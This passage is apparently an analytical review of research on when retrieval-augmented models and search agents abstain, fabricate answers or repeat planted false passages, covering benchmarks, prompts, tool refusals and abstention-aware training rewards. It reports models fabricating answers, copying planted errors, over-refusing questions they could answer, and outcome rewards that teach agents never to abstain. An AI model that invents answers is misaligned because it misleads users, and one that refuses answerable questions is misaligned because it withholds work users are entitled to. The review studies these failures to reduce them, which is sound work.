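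Joren and colleagues labeled texts automatically by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions, a worked example, and each question with its text. The model's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Labels produced by searching the text for the reference answer, which requires already having the answer, matched on 81%.

In one study, adding retrieved text made models abstain less. Abstention fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers call this paradoxical and suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident.

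These figures are weaker evidence of harm than they look. The paper doesn't name the question set it used, but its appendix gives the same 100% for Gemini on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. If the figures come from FreshQA, most of the drop in abstention was appropriate, because the retrieved text was sufficient for 77.4% of those questions. A model that abstained only when the text was insufficient, and always did so then, would have abstained on 22.6%, not far from Gemini's 18.6%.

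Of the 115 hand-labelled cases, 52 had insufficient text. On those, five models abstained 50% to 73% of the time, gave wrong answers 15% to 40% of the time and were right 8% to 23% of the time. On larger question sets, the models often gave more wrong answers relative to abstentions, especially when a question needed several facts. Even with sufficient text, GPT-4o got 12.7% of cases wrong.

On the larger sets, the strongest models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Some of these answers came from memory, and some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In others, the text supplied the one fact the model lacked. A loop that abstained whenever its text was insufficient would lose these correct answers, so Joren and colleagues use sufficiency as one signal alongside the model's own confidence.

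### Searching a collection without the answer

*LiveBrowseComp* describes three tests of whether search agents discover answers or mostly check their own guesses. In the first, six models answered questions from four hard benchmarks without tools. The researchers scored them by pass@4, which counts a question as right if at least one of four attempts is right. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, pass@4 averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% without tools, and search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started from 20.4% and gained 49.4 points. A high score with search can therefore reflect either effective searching or what the model already knew.

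The second was a removed-evidence test on BrowseComp-Plus, which left only irrelevant and misleading pages to find. The table gives pass@4.

| Model | Closed-book | Search, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

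The third test examined the queries that agents wrote when the evidence was available. The researchers classified each query by whether its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning or in a search result. For every model tested, more than half of the queries fell into the first group, and the share passed 60% late in the runs. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agent used it within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model.

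The researchers call this pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence. On their account, an agent guesses from memory and searches mainly to confirm the guess. If it finds no confirmation, the misleading pages lead it away from an answer it could have given correctly.

The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% doesn't establish this, because the judging model compares the agent's final answer with the reference, and a response without an answer counts as incorrect. An agent that searched, found nothing and abstained on every question would score zero, as would one that made up every answer. The appendix doesn't report abstentions and fabrications separately.

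The two arms also had different instructions, which may explain part of the fall. The closed-book prompt told the model to commit to its best answer and make an educated guess when uncertain. The default search prompt told it to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. Runs that hit the limit on steps or text received another message with an instruction to give a final answer, but no instruction to guess.

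The closed-book figure may overstate what the model knows because it is a pass@4 score. A model that names four different universities gets full credit if one of them is right. If every attempt at every question had the same independent chance of success, a pass@4 of 26.1% would correspond to about 7% per attempt. If the model instead got the same questions right every time, the per-attempt rate would also be 26.1%. The actual rate lies somewhere between. This matters because a model should keep an answer that it reliably remembers, but has little reason to defend one that it gets right only once in four guesses.

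The test does show that agents gave far fewer correct answers after a fruitless search than when told to guess from memory. Finding out whether they also fabricated more would require matched prompts and separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions. Some fabrication seems likely, because in Chandradevan and colleagues' removed-evidence test, Claude Opus 5.5 almost never abstained on one set of questions until the prompt included an invitation to abstain. But that test used a different model and different instructions.

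The evidence about queries supports the researchers' account better because it doesn't depend on how the final answer is scored, but it also has gaps. The first query in a run can't come from a search result, and a query that rewords a clue from the question doesn't clearly fit either category. A relevant page may also look useless at first. If a question describes a person through six clues, a page about that person means little until the other clues point to the same person. Even so, evidence use below a third fits the behaviour of Zhuang and colleagues' BM25 agent, which found more of the evidence than it opened.

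### Questions about the last 90 days

The researchers then wrote 335 questions that a model shouldn't be able to answer from memory. Each depends on a fact published in the 90 days before they built the set. They took the facts from sources such as film, game, sports and earthquake databases, and filtered out widely reported events. One question describes a film made by two production companies, one of them named after a 1970s budgeting method, with the same person as director and lead actor. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

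Checkers looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence and dropped a question if they found any. They also dropped any question that one of three testers could solve within half an hour. A separate group of people then solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the original BrowseComp questions, so the two sets are about equally hard for a person with a search engine.

On LiveBrowseComp, all the models scored below 2% closed-book. With live web search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract of *LiveBrowseComp* puts the drop at 25 to 40 points, but the published scores show drops of 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, averaging about 29.

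Being unable to rely on memory probably explains much of this drop, but other factors may have contributed. Search-time contamination may have raised the BrowseComp scores but not the new ones, because nobody had published answers to the new questions. All the agents also used the same search service, which may cover obscure new pages less well than older ones. The paper's claim that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance is rather strong. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new questions was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version, and with 11 models that difference could easily be due to chance.

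These scores don't give a fabrication rate either. Even the best agent failed on more than half of the questions, but the results don't show how often it reported that it had failed.

### One false passage

In the removed-evidence test, the remaining pages failed to support the right answer. A passage can also state a wrong one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, built a benchmark called GRAB-RAG to compare the two situations on the same questions. It uses Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, and HotpotQA. Each question comes with five passages, in one of four versions:

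- Supportive: every passage is one that supports the answer, repeated to fill the five places.
- Degraded: three places hold supporting passages, and two hold related passages without the answer.
- Missing: all five are related passages without the answer.
- Misleading: one supporting passage has a false answer in place of the true one, and the other four are related passages without the answer.

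For example, when the question was who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", the software replaced "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the passage alone. It produced usable replacements for 532 of the 1,000 questions. Setiawan tested three small open-weight models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, without training them further.

When the prompt told the models to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information, they answered at most 1% of these questions when the evidence was missing. When given the misleading passage, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and question set. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were right.

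The instruction was to judge whether there was enough information, and the misleading version often contained enough. Its text makes Anne Archer a plausible answer, so it meets Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient. A model that gives her name has copied an error rather than fabricated an answer. Fabrication is more likely among the roughly one third of answers that were neither correct nor the planted error.

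Setiawan counts every answer in the misleading version as a failure, even a correct one. This standard is hard to meet because a reader with only these five passages often couldn't detect the change. One edit moved an eruption of Mount Etna from 2017 to 1997, and nothing in the edited sentence shows that the date is wrong. The models could seldom answer from memory either, getting only 12% of these questions right closed-book. Other edits were easy to spot, such as one that named the Samuel Adams Brewery as Indonesia's opponent in a war. In a manual check of 200 edited passages, 13% were incoherent in this way.

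The models answered misleading cases much more often on Natural Questions (about 63%) than on HotpotQA (about 20%). Setiawan suggests that a changed name disrupts the chain of facts in a HotpotQA question, which makes the edit easier to notice. A simpler explanation is that HotpotQA questions need two pages, and the misleading version leaves one out. It includes one edited page and four passages from outside the supporting set, so abstaining is reasonable even if the model doesn't notice the edit.

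Other instructions and checks changed how often the models answered. The table gives averages over the three models and two question sets.

| Method | Answered, misleading passage | Answered, supportive passages |
|---|---|---|
| No advice on abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to abstain if information is lacking | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstains if a confident closed-book answer differs | 13.3% | 33.4% |
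| Abstains if a passage contradicts a confident closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Even the first prompt asked for a decision field with the value "answer" or "abstain", so the model in every row had the option to abstain.

Step-by-step reasoning helped little, because the model was still reasoning about whether the text was sufficient. The last two methods, which add the model's memory as a second source, cut the answers to misleading cases by about two thirds. But they don't show whether the passage or the memory is wrong, so they also made the model abstain when the passages were supportive and it misremembered. The version that directly compared the answers from the passages and from memory discarded about half of the correct answers that the model gave when it was only told to abstain if information was lacking. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend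 deploying them.

### Refusing questions the model can answer

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B, in the same compressed form, and found an error in the opposite direction. The prompt told the model to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Each condition had 147 runs.

| Condition | Correct | Abstained |
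|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages, told to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

The model answered more questions correctly with no passages than with relevant ones. From memory, it named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team, but it replied "Not enough information" when the search missed the fact. With irrelevant passages it abstained every time, although it could answer most of the questions.

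The runs repeat only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous people and places. Even if the model abstained on all 37, it might still answer up to about 8% of similar questions. The closed-book prompt also had to be different, so the comparison changes both the instructions and the passages. But the contrast is large enough to leave little doubt that the model followed the restriction very closely.

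This result is closer to GRAB-RAG's than the headline findings suggest, because Llama 3.1 8B almost never answered in either study when the evidence was missing. Fasolino also altered retrieved passages, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid. The model repeated the false detail in 10.8% of runs with one altered passage, 23.5% with two and 15.2% with three. Abstention rose from 34.8% with one altered passage to 62.9% with three. More than half of the responses that repeated a false detail also declined to commit to an answer, so a refusal doesn't show that the model noticed the error.

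In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted wrong answers separately from refusals, which the *LiveBrowseComp* test did not do. They first asked each model the questions many times without documents to find the ones it usually got right. They then supplied ten passages. The table shows the results for the questions that Qwen-2.5-7B knew by this measure. Correct answers are the remainder after subtracting wrong answers and refusals.

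| Passages supplied | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0% |
| Ten irrelevant | 14.5% | 50.0% | 35.5% |
| One supporting, nine irrelevant | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0% |

Ten irrelevant passages lowered the model's accuracy by 64 points on questions it could usually answer. Refusals account for 35.5 of those points, and new wrong answers for 28.3. If something similar happened to the agents with no evidence to find, their lower scores would reflect both refusals and fabricated answers. But a test of one 7-billion-parameter model reading chosen passages isn't enough to establish the proportions for a much larger agent that searches for itself.

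A single supporting passage ended the refusals, even with nine irrelevant ones around it, so the amount of irrelevant text can't have been the main problem. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in how well a model's confidence tracked its accuracy. They measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed. For Llama on English questions, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones and 0.026 when one of the ten supported the answer. Confidence was therefore least reliable when all the passages were irrelevant, which is when a loop would most need it.

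They also tried two ways of training Qwen to refuse. The first, R-tuning, taught it to respond "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong without documents. This made the problem worse, and with ten irrelevant passages the model refused 67.8% of the questions it knew. The second put irrelevant passages into the training examples and rewarded the right answer whenever the model knew it. That cut refusals to 27.0% and wrong answers to 15.8%. But the model now refused 17.1% of these questions even when a supporting passage was present, which the untrained model never did.

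### Telling the failures apart

These experiments involve at least three mechanisms, which need different remedies. The Shirley Temple question shows how the mechanisms differ when her page is missing from the snapshot.

A model that answers "Secretary of State for Education" has relied on a related passage about Shirley Williams. The log contains that passage, and if the experimenter blocks it and reruns the question, the answer should change. Better judgement of what a passage supports would help here, but not with the Anne Archer edit, where the passage did support the answer and only a second source could have exposed the error.

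Suppose instead that the model reliably answers "Chief of Protocol" closed-book, but stops giving that answer after reading five passages about Temple's films. Depending on the run, it may refuse to answer or invent a post. The final response alone doesn't identify the cause, but repeated closed-book runs can, by showing that the model answers correctly without the passages.

A model can also remember the answer but decline to give it because the prompt restricts it to the passages. This is correct behaviour if the user needs every answer to come from a given set of documents, as a lawyer might, but too literal if the user simply wanted the fact. Changing the prompt to allow memory should remove these refusals, and Thakur and colleagues saw refusals of answerable questions fall sharply when they made that change. Fasolino didn't test the irrelevant passages with a more permissive prompt,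 so in some of the 147 abstentions the model could have abandoned the answer it remembered rather than withheld it because of the prompt.

If the prompt allows the model to answer from memory, the model can name Temple's real post or make one up, and the retrieved passages can't show which it has done. An experimenter can estimate the tradeoff by running the removed-evidence test with and without this permission, then counting how many refusals become correct answers and how many become wrong ones.

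## Making the loop abstain at run time

Whether it is worth losing some correct answers to avoid wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

Answering therefore beats abstaining when

p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 3, its probability of being right should be above 0.75, and with c = 9, above 0.9. One way to choose c is to ask how many correct answers users would give up to avoid one wrong one.

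The same rule can score finished products. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) sets c at 4, which gives a threshold of 0.8. The products were not told about the penalty, so the scores reflect how each one behaves as sold. On this scale, the invented model would score −0.80 points per question closed-book, with 400 correct and 300 wrong answers out of 1,000, and 0.32 with search, with 800 correct and 120 wrong.

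A developer can apply the rule to a loop without retraining the model. That matters because outsiders can't change the weights of most commercial models.

### The argument for a penalty, and a reply

As Kalai and colleagues argue, a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers sets c at 0, so guessing always beats abstaining. They propose that tests state the penalty in each question. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model wins under some penalties and a bold one under others. If it is stated, one model can do well under all of them by guessing when guessing is free and abstaining when errors are expensive. (Their 2025 paper pairs the 0.75 threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

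Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, independently, and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table shows the results without and with this check when the question doesn't mention scoring. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published scores.

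| Model | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check lowers every model's score on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, but raises every model's score once c is a little over 0.5. When the questions included penalties of 3 and 9, the models abstained more often, but without the check all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained every time.

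The experiment shows that scoring can reverse the choice between two systems, but it doesn't establish the larger claim about how much of today's fabrication comes from developers tuning their models to such tests.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject Kalai and colleagues' claim that hallucinations aren't inevitable, since a model can abstain when uncertain. They argue that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, can only continue text and has no mechanism for withholding it. In their view, a low probability for a word shows that the word has little precedent in the training text, not that the model recognises its own ignorance. Rewarding "I don't know" in training just teaches the model another phrase to produce in certain contexts. They propose a separate program, the Licensing Oracle, which checks each proposed answer against a structured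 store of facts and forces an abstention if the answer fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their own earlier experiments.

The first part of this reply is weak. "I don't know" is also a continuation, and a model that produces it has in effect abstained. Experiments can measure whether the model abstains on the right questions, which is what matters.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) provides some evidence that small open models produce a usable signal of when they are likely to be wrong. Its main tests covered 12 versions of four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answering short factual questions without search. When forced to answer every question, the models were right about 47% of the time. When software released only the answers that the models rated as likely to be right, after those ratings were corrected for overconfidence, they answered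 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's practical advice, to decide outside the model whether to answer, is sounder. But a store of facts prevents false answers only if its facts are correct, and it blocks every true answer it doesn't cover.

### Permission in the prompt

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the prompt. Moon tested two kinds. One stated a threshold and the matching reward for abstaining, and the other limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". The table shows average abstention on 500 questions.

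| Prompt | No threshold stated | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reply line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Providing a specific reply line for abstaining had a large effect on how often the loop abstained, while changing the threshold had little effect. Without the reply line, a stricter threshold made abstention slightly less common. With other wordings at a threshold of 0.75, abstention rates ranged from 9% to 55%.

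A high abstention rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is estimating how likely it is to be right. With the reply line, these models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions at every threshold and got 81% to 84% of those right. At a threshold of 0.5 they withheld many answers worth giving, and at 0.9 they weren't accurate enough to justify answering at all.

Large models respond somewhat better to a stated penalty, as the four in the SimpleQA experiment did, but not reliably. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that telling models to use their stated confidence to avoid the penalty barely changed how often they abstained. According to Moon, the models in *I-CALM* (2026) were far more sensitive to a reward for abstaining than to the size of the penalty. A prompt for a search loop should therefore specify the exact wording of a "not found" reply and leave the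 abstention threshold to software.

Giving an agent the exact word for abstaining isn't enough to make it abstain reliably in a search loop. Chandradevan and colleagues told their agents how to write "unknown" as a final answer. With the evidence removed, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on only 24.4% of the questions on average. Adding a sentence that required "unknown" when the results held no supporting evidence raised the average to 32.3%.

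### Checking the evidence and the draft

Before the loop answers, software can use Joren and colleagues' sufficiency test, which asks a model whether the retrieved text settles the question, and let the loop answer only if it does. To run the test with less computation, they chose FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model that matched human labels on 88% of their difficult cases. FLAMe reads the text in chunks of 1,600 tokens and accepts the whole text if any chunk is sufficient. It can therefore reject sufficient text when the evidence is split between chunks. In the Shirley Temple question, for example, one chunk may identify the actress and another list her posts.

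Strong models often answer correctly from insufficient text, so Joren and colleagues don't rely on the sufficiency label alone to decide when to abstain. A smaller model combines the label with the answering model's confidence, and the developer sets how cautious the system should be. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

In a loop, the check needs three outcomes: answer, search again, or give up. Thakur and colleagues' *Minecraft* loop offered only the first two.

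The evidence check runs before the model drafts an answer. Suppose the passages state that Temple was Chief of Protocol, but the model drafts "ambassador to the United Nations". The passages contain enough to answer the question, so the evidence check passes and the error gets through. A draft-answer check catches it by testing whether the passages support, or entail, that particular answer. Neither check catches a false passage that the model repeats faithfully, like the altered ones in GRAB-RAG.

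The draft check has to test the whole claim. Most wrong answers in Chandradevan and colleagues' removed-evidence test repeated words from an irrelevant passage, so a check that only looked for the answer in the retrieved text would have accepted them. For example, "Secretary of State for Education" appears in the passage on Shirley Williams, but that passage doesn't support the claim that Shirley Temple held the post.

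Joren and colleagues tested an entailment model on their labelled cases, using reference answers in place of drafts. When the model accepted a text as support, the text was sufficient 94% of the time, but the model recognised only 73% of the sufficient texts. A draft check of this quality would block many well-supported answers along with the fabricated ones. The test cases were deliberately hard, and drafts may be easier or harder to check than reference answers.

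The loop can also check an answer by writing a second draft and comparing the two, as in the SimpleQA experiment. Each draft should come from its own searches, because two drafts based on the same misleading passage can easily give the same wrong answer.

The model can also assess its own draft. In Moon's version, the model gives its best answer, then reads the question and that answer in a new conversation and chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". The software records the probability that the model assigns to "correct", converts it into an estimate of p using a correction learned from labelled questions, and compares that estimate with the threshold.

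With this method, unlike with the prompt, the models answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. They answered 46% at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With c = 1, the method scored 0.13 points per question higher than the reply line. With c = 3, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Without the correction, the models scored below constant abstention at 0.75. They also did so when Moon learned the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure subjects. One model needed more than 100 labelled questions to beat constant abstention at 0.75, and 200 were enough. A developer would therefore want at least a few hundred labelled questions of the kind users ask, including some for which the search finds only irrelevant passages, since Zhou and colleagues found confidence least reliable there. Moon's experiments had no search, so how well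 the method works in a loop is unknown.

### A search tool that can refuse

An ordinary search tool returns its best five passages even if none of them is useful. A failed search therefore looks just like a successful one, and the model has to tell them apart itself. Chandradevan and colleagues changed the tool so that it could report failure, without changing the model or the search engine.

The experiment ran agents on 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, each with and without its evidence. Of 2,837 candidates from Natural Questions, only those 257 had an answer that BM25 could find easily and that disappeared from the results once its source articles were removed. In the runs without evidence, the software deleted about 30 passages per question, plus any other passage that contained the answer, and then refilled the search results to five passages. A scan of all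 266,969 passages shown to the agents in these runs found none with the answer.

The agents could search up to eight times. When a search was due to fail, the tool returned one of five messages. The agents had no warning that this could happen. The table shows how often the agents abstained on questions without evidence, averaged over the two question sets. The last column covers both Qwen3 models and Haiku 4.5.

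| What the tool returns | Qwen3-8B | Haiku 4.5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 13.8% | 28.2% | 24.4% |
| The passages, with a warning that they may be irrelevant | 18.3% | 29.4% | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 91.2% | 48.5% | 79.4% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 89.7% | 49.7% | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 94.0% | 57.3% | 83.7% |
| The explanation and advice on what to do | 96.8% | 80.7% | 92.5% |

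The explanation given to the agent was that the tool had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information. The advice to try a different query or answer "unknown" made a large difference to Haiku. The warning did very little, probably because the agent could still copy from the passages.

With the explained refusal, wrong answers from the three agents fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Results for other agents were quite different. The next table gives percentages for the ordinary tool, the extra sentence in the prompt, and the explained refusal. "Right" means a correct answer that no retrieved passage contained.

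| Agent | Abstained | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 / 19 / 94 | 82 / 78 / 5 | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 / 42 / 100 | 62 / 53 / 0 | 5 / 4 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 / 36 / 57 | 50 / 47 / 26 | 12 / 8 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 / 14 / 3 | 41 / 35 / 40 | 32 / 28 / 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 / 21 / 4 | 51 / 47 / 47 | 41 / 26 / 45 |
| Search-R1 | 0 / – / 1 | 96 / – / 94 | 4 / – / 5 |

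The remaining runs ended without a usable answer, including about a quarter of Sonnet 5.5's.

Search-R1 has no system prompt, so there was nowhere to add the extra sentence. The model, whose training had never rewarded abstaining, responded to refusals by increasing its searches from about three per question to about five, and then answered anyway. After receiving four refusals and no other results, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius."

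For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 together, the refusal raised abstention from 1.4% to 3.2%, while the prompt raised it to 17.3%. Adding advice to the refusal hardly helped. Perhaps these models give less weight to instructions in a tool's output, which would be sensible protection against malicious web pages, but the study didn't test this. Developers therefore have to try both the refusal and the prompt with the model they are using.

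According to the paper's summary, the refusal left accuracy on answerable questions unchanged. This follows from the design, because the researchers knew which questions lacked evidence and never triggered a refusal on the others. The number of searches is also described as unchanged, but Qwen3-8B's average on HotpotQA rose from 1.4 to 4.1 with the explained refusal, and the added advice reduced it to 1.7.

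### When memory is good enough

With the explained refusal, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 still answered 39% of the questions correctly. Many of these answers probably came from real recall, since the Claude models' queries often included a suspected answer, and the software then had to remove extra passages that contained it. A user who only wants the fact is better off with a correct answer from recall than with "unknown".

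But the two models were also wrong on 43% of the questions, so 47% of the answers they gave were right. By the threshold rule, answering at that accuracy is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.9. String matching rejects some correct answers, so the true limit is somewhat higher, but still far below 3. The models hardly ever abstained, so they gave many low-confidence answers along with the high-confidence ones. Ideally, they would replace the low-confidence answers with "unknown" and keep the rest.

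The extra sentence in the prompt didn't separate correct answers from wrong ones well either, at least for Opus. It removed 16 points of correct answers and only 4 points of wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least four times as bad as a lost correct one. For Sonnet, it removed about 3 points of correct answers and 6 of wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than roughly half as bad as a lost correct one. These ratios are imprecise because they come from a few hundred questions, but the prompt clearly made Opus withhold many correct answers.

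If every answer must come from a given collection, an unsupported answer is a failure even when it is true, so the stricter prompt is right for both models. The trade-off also depends on the questions. If they were about a company's private files, the models could almost never answer from memory, and the 39% would shrink towards zero.

A loop could also return the remembered answer, labeled as unconfirmed by the search. The study's agents had to finish with a few words on a single line, which left little room for such a label.

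### Detectors that have to guess

A real tool has to detect from the results of each search whether a question lacks evidence. Even a perfect detector would be less effective than the refusals above, because those applied to every search on a question whose evidence was gone, including one that would have correctly identified the actress in *Kiss and Tell*. When Chandradevan and colleagues refused only the searches whose results the deletion had changed, abstention fell from 94% to 75% for Qwen3-8B and from 57% to 47% for Haiku.

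They then tried detectors that could run in practice:

- The score detector looks only at the BM25 scores. It uses 14 statistics, such as the top score and the gaps below it, to estimate whether the list contains an answer. It adds almost no delay.
- The reranker detector has a second model score each passage against the query and refuses if even the best one scores too low.
- The judge has Qwen3-8B read every passage and discard those that can't support an answer or supply a link towards it. The tool refuses if none are left.

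The researchers set the score detector to refuse wrongly on at most 5% of answerable questions in a separate calibration set. They tested the reranker with limits of 5% and 10%, and the judge with no limit. The table shows averages over both question sets for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns count questions on which the tool refused at least once.

| Detector | Refused, evidence missing | Refused, answerable | Abstained, evidence missing | Correct, answerable |
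|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 13.8% | 29.8% |
| Scores, 5% limit | 26.5% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 29.7% |
| Reranker, 5% limit | 32.5% | 5.2% | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| Reranker, 10% limit | 53.7% | 9.8% | 45.1% | 30.2% |
| Judge | 66.1% | 31.4% | 55.4% | 28.7% |

The judge wrongly refused on nearly a third of the answerable questions, yet Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by only about one point. The model missed 70% of these questions anyway, so many of the refusals fell on questions it would have got wrong, and it could also search again after a refusal. A more accurate agent can lose more correct answers to wrong refusals. With Haiku, the judge wrongly refused on 52% of the answerable HotpotQA questions, and accuracy dropped from 54.0% to 45.3%.

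A limit set for one agent doesn't carry over to another. The detectors were calibrated on Qwen3-8B's queries. Haiku writes different queries and more of them, and when used with Haiku, the score detector wrongly refused 12% to 14% of answerable questions.

Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that the detector limits the method for agents that obey refusals. That fits the Qwen3 models, whose abstention rose in step with the share of questions refused, but it fits Haiku less well. On HotpotQA, the score detector refused at least once on 67% of the questions without evidence, yet Haiku's abstention rose only from 40.7% to 42.0%. Haiku makes about six searches per question there, so it may receive one refusal along with several ordinary lists of passages, any of which can supply a wrong answer. To raise abstention in such an agent, the tool would have to refuse most of the failed searches in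 a run.

### What a false refusal costs

With the score detector, Qwen3-32B's wrong answers on HotpotQA questions without evidence fell from 55.0% to 41.0%. But its correct answers from memory on those questions also fell, from 3.3% to 2.3%, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 28.3%.

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions and the collection lacks the answer to 100 of them. The detector prevents 14 wrong answers and loses one correct answer among the 100. Among the other 900, it loses about 33 correct answers. The change in the total score is

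14c − 34

The detector makes the system 20 points worse when c = 1 and 8 points better when c = 3. It breaks even when c is about 2.4.

If the collection lacks the answer to 300 of the 1,000 questions, the detector prevents 42 wrong answers and loses about 29 correct ones, 3 from memory and 26 from the answerable questions. Using it is then worthwhile whenever c is above 0.7. The same detector can therefore be harmful on a collection that covers nearly everything users ask and useful on one with many gaps.

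This calculation probably underrates the detector, because the published results for answerable questions give only the share of correct answers. Qwen3-32B failed on 68% of these questions even with the ordinary tool, so some of the detector's refusals must have replaced wrong answers with abstentions. A developer can count these cases by running the loop with and without the detector on a few hundred logged questions, and can use the same log to estimate how often the collection has no answer.

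## Training a search agent to abstain

A tool refusal or an extra sentence in the prompt helps only if the model acts on it. Search-R1 kept answering when all its searches were refused, because it had been trained to answer. Several teams therefore changed the training in 2026.

### What outcome reward teaches

Search-R1 trains a model to search a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia, with three passages returned per query and at most four searches. Software compares the model's final answer with the reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

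Many search agents learn from such rewards through group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt i gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. (The released 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 used an older method, PPO, which estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group. The reward is the same.)

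Suppose two of eight attempts are right, five are wrong and one is an abstention. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73. The other six attempts, including the abstention, get −0.58 each. If none of the eight is right, every reward is 0 and the agent learns nothing from them. Abstaining therefore never gets a positive advantage and can never score higher than a guess, as on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

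*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with ReSearch, a version of the same model trained with this kind of reward. On 80 questions, with a prompt that permitted "I don't know", abstentions fell from 15 to 3, while right answers rose from 33 to 41 and wrong ones from 32 to 36. In net terms, two thirds of the lost abstentions became right answers, so abstaining less on answerable questions is not entirely harmful.

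That defence doesn't work for the questions in *EchoSpec* whose evidence was deleted, where Search-R1's recipe nearly eliminated abstention within 100 training steps. But those abstentions were poorly targeted to begin with, since every model in that test abstained only 5 to 10 points more often with the evidence deleted than with it in place.

Some of the loss also depends on the prompt. The released Search-R1 abstained on 0.2% of the deleted-evidence questions with its own prompt and on 36.6% with one that permitted abstention. With the second prompt, it also abstained on 30.2% of the questions whose evidence was intact.

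### A reward that depends on the question

The obvious fix is to reward abstention. Zhang and colleagues do this in Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL). A correct answer still receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, but an abstention receives a reward r that depends on the question.

To set r, they first run an agent trained without any abstention reward on each training question and estimate its chance of success, p. They raise any p below 0.05 to 0.05. The base reward for abstaining is then

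r = 1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Refusing takes less work than a search over several steps, so models drift towards it, and a lower γ counters this by making abstention pay less.

| Chance of success, p | Base reward for abstaining, γ = 1 | Base reward for abstaining, γ = 0.2 |
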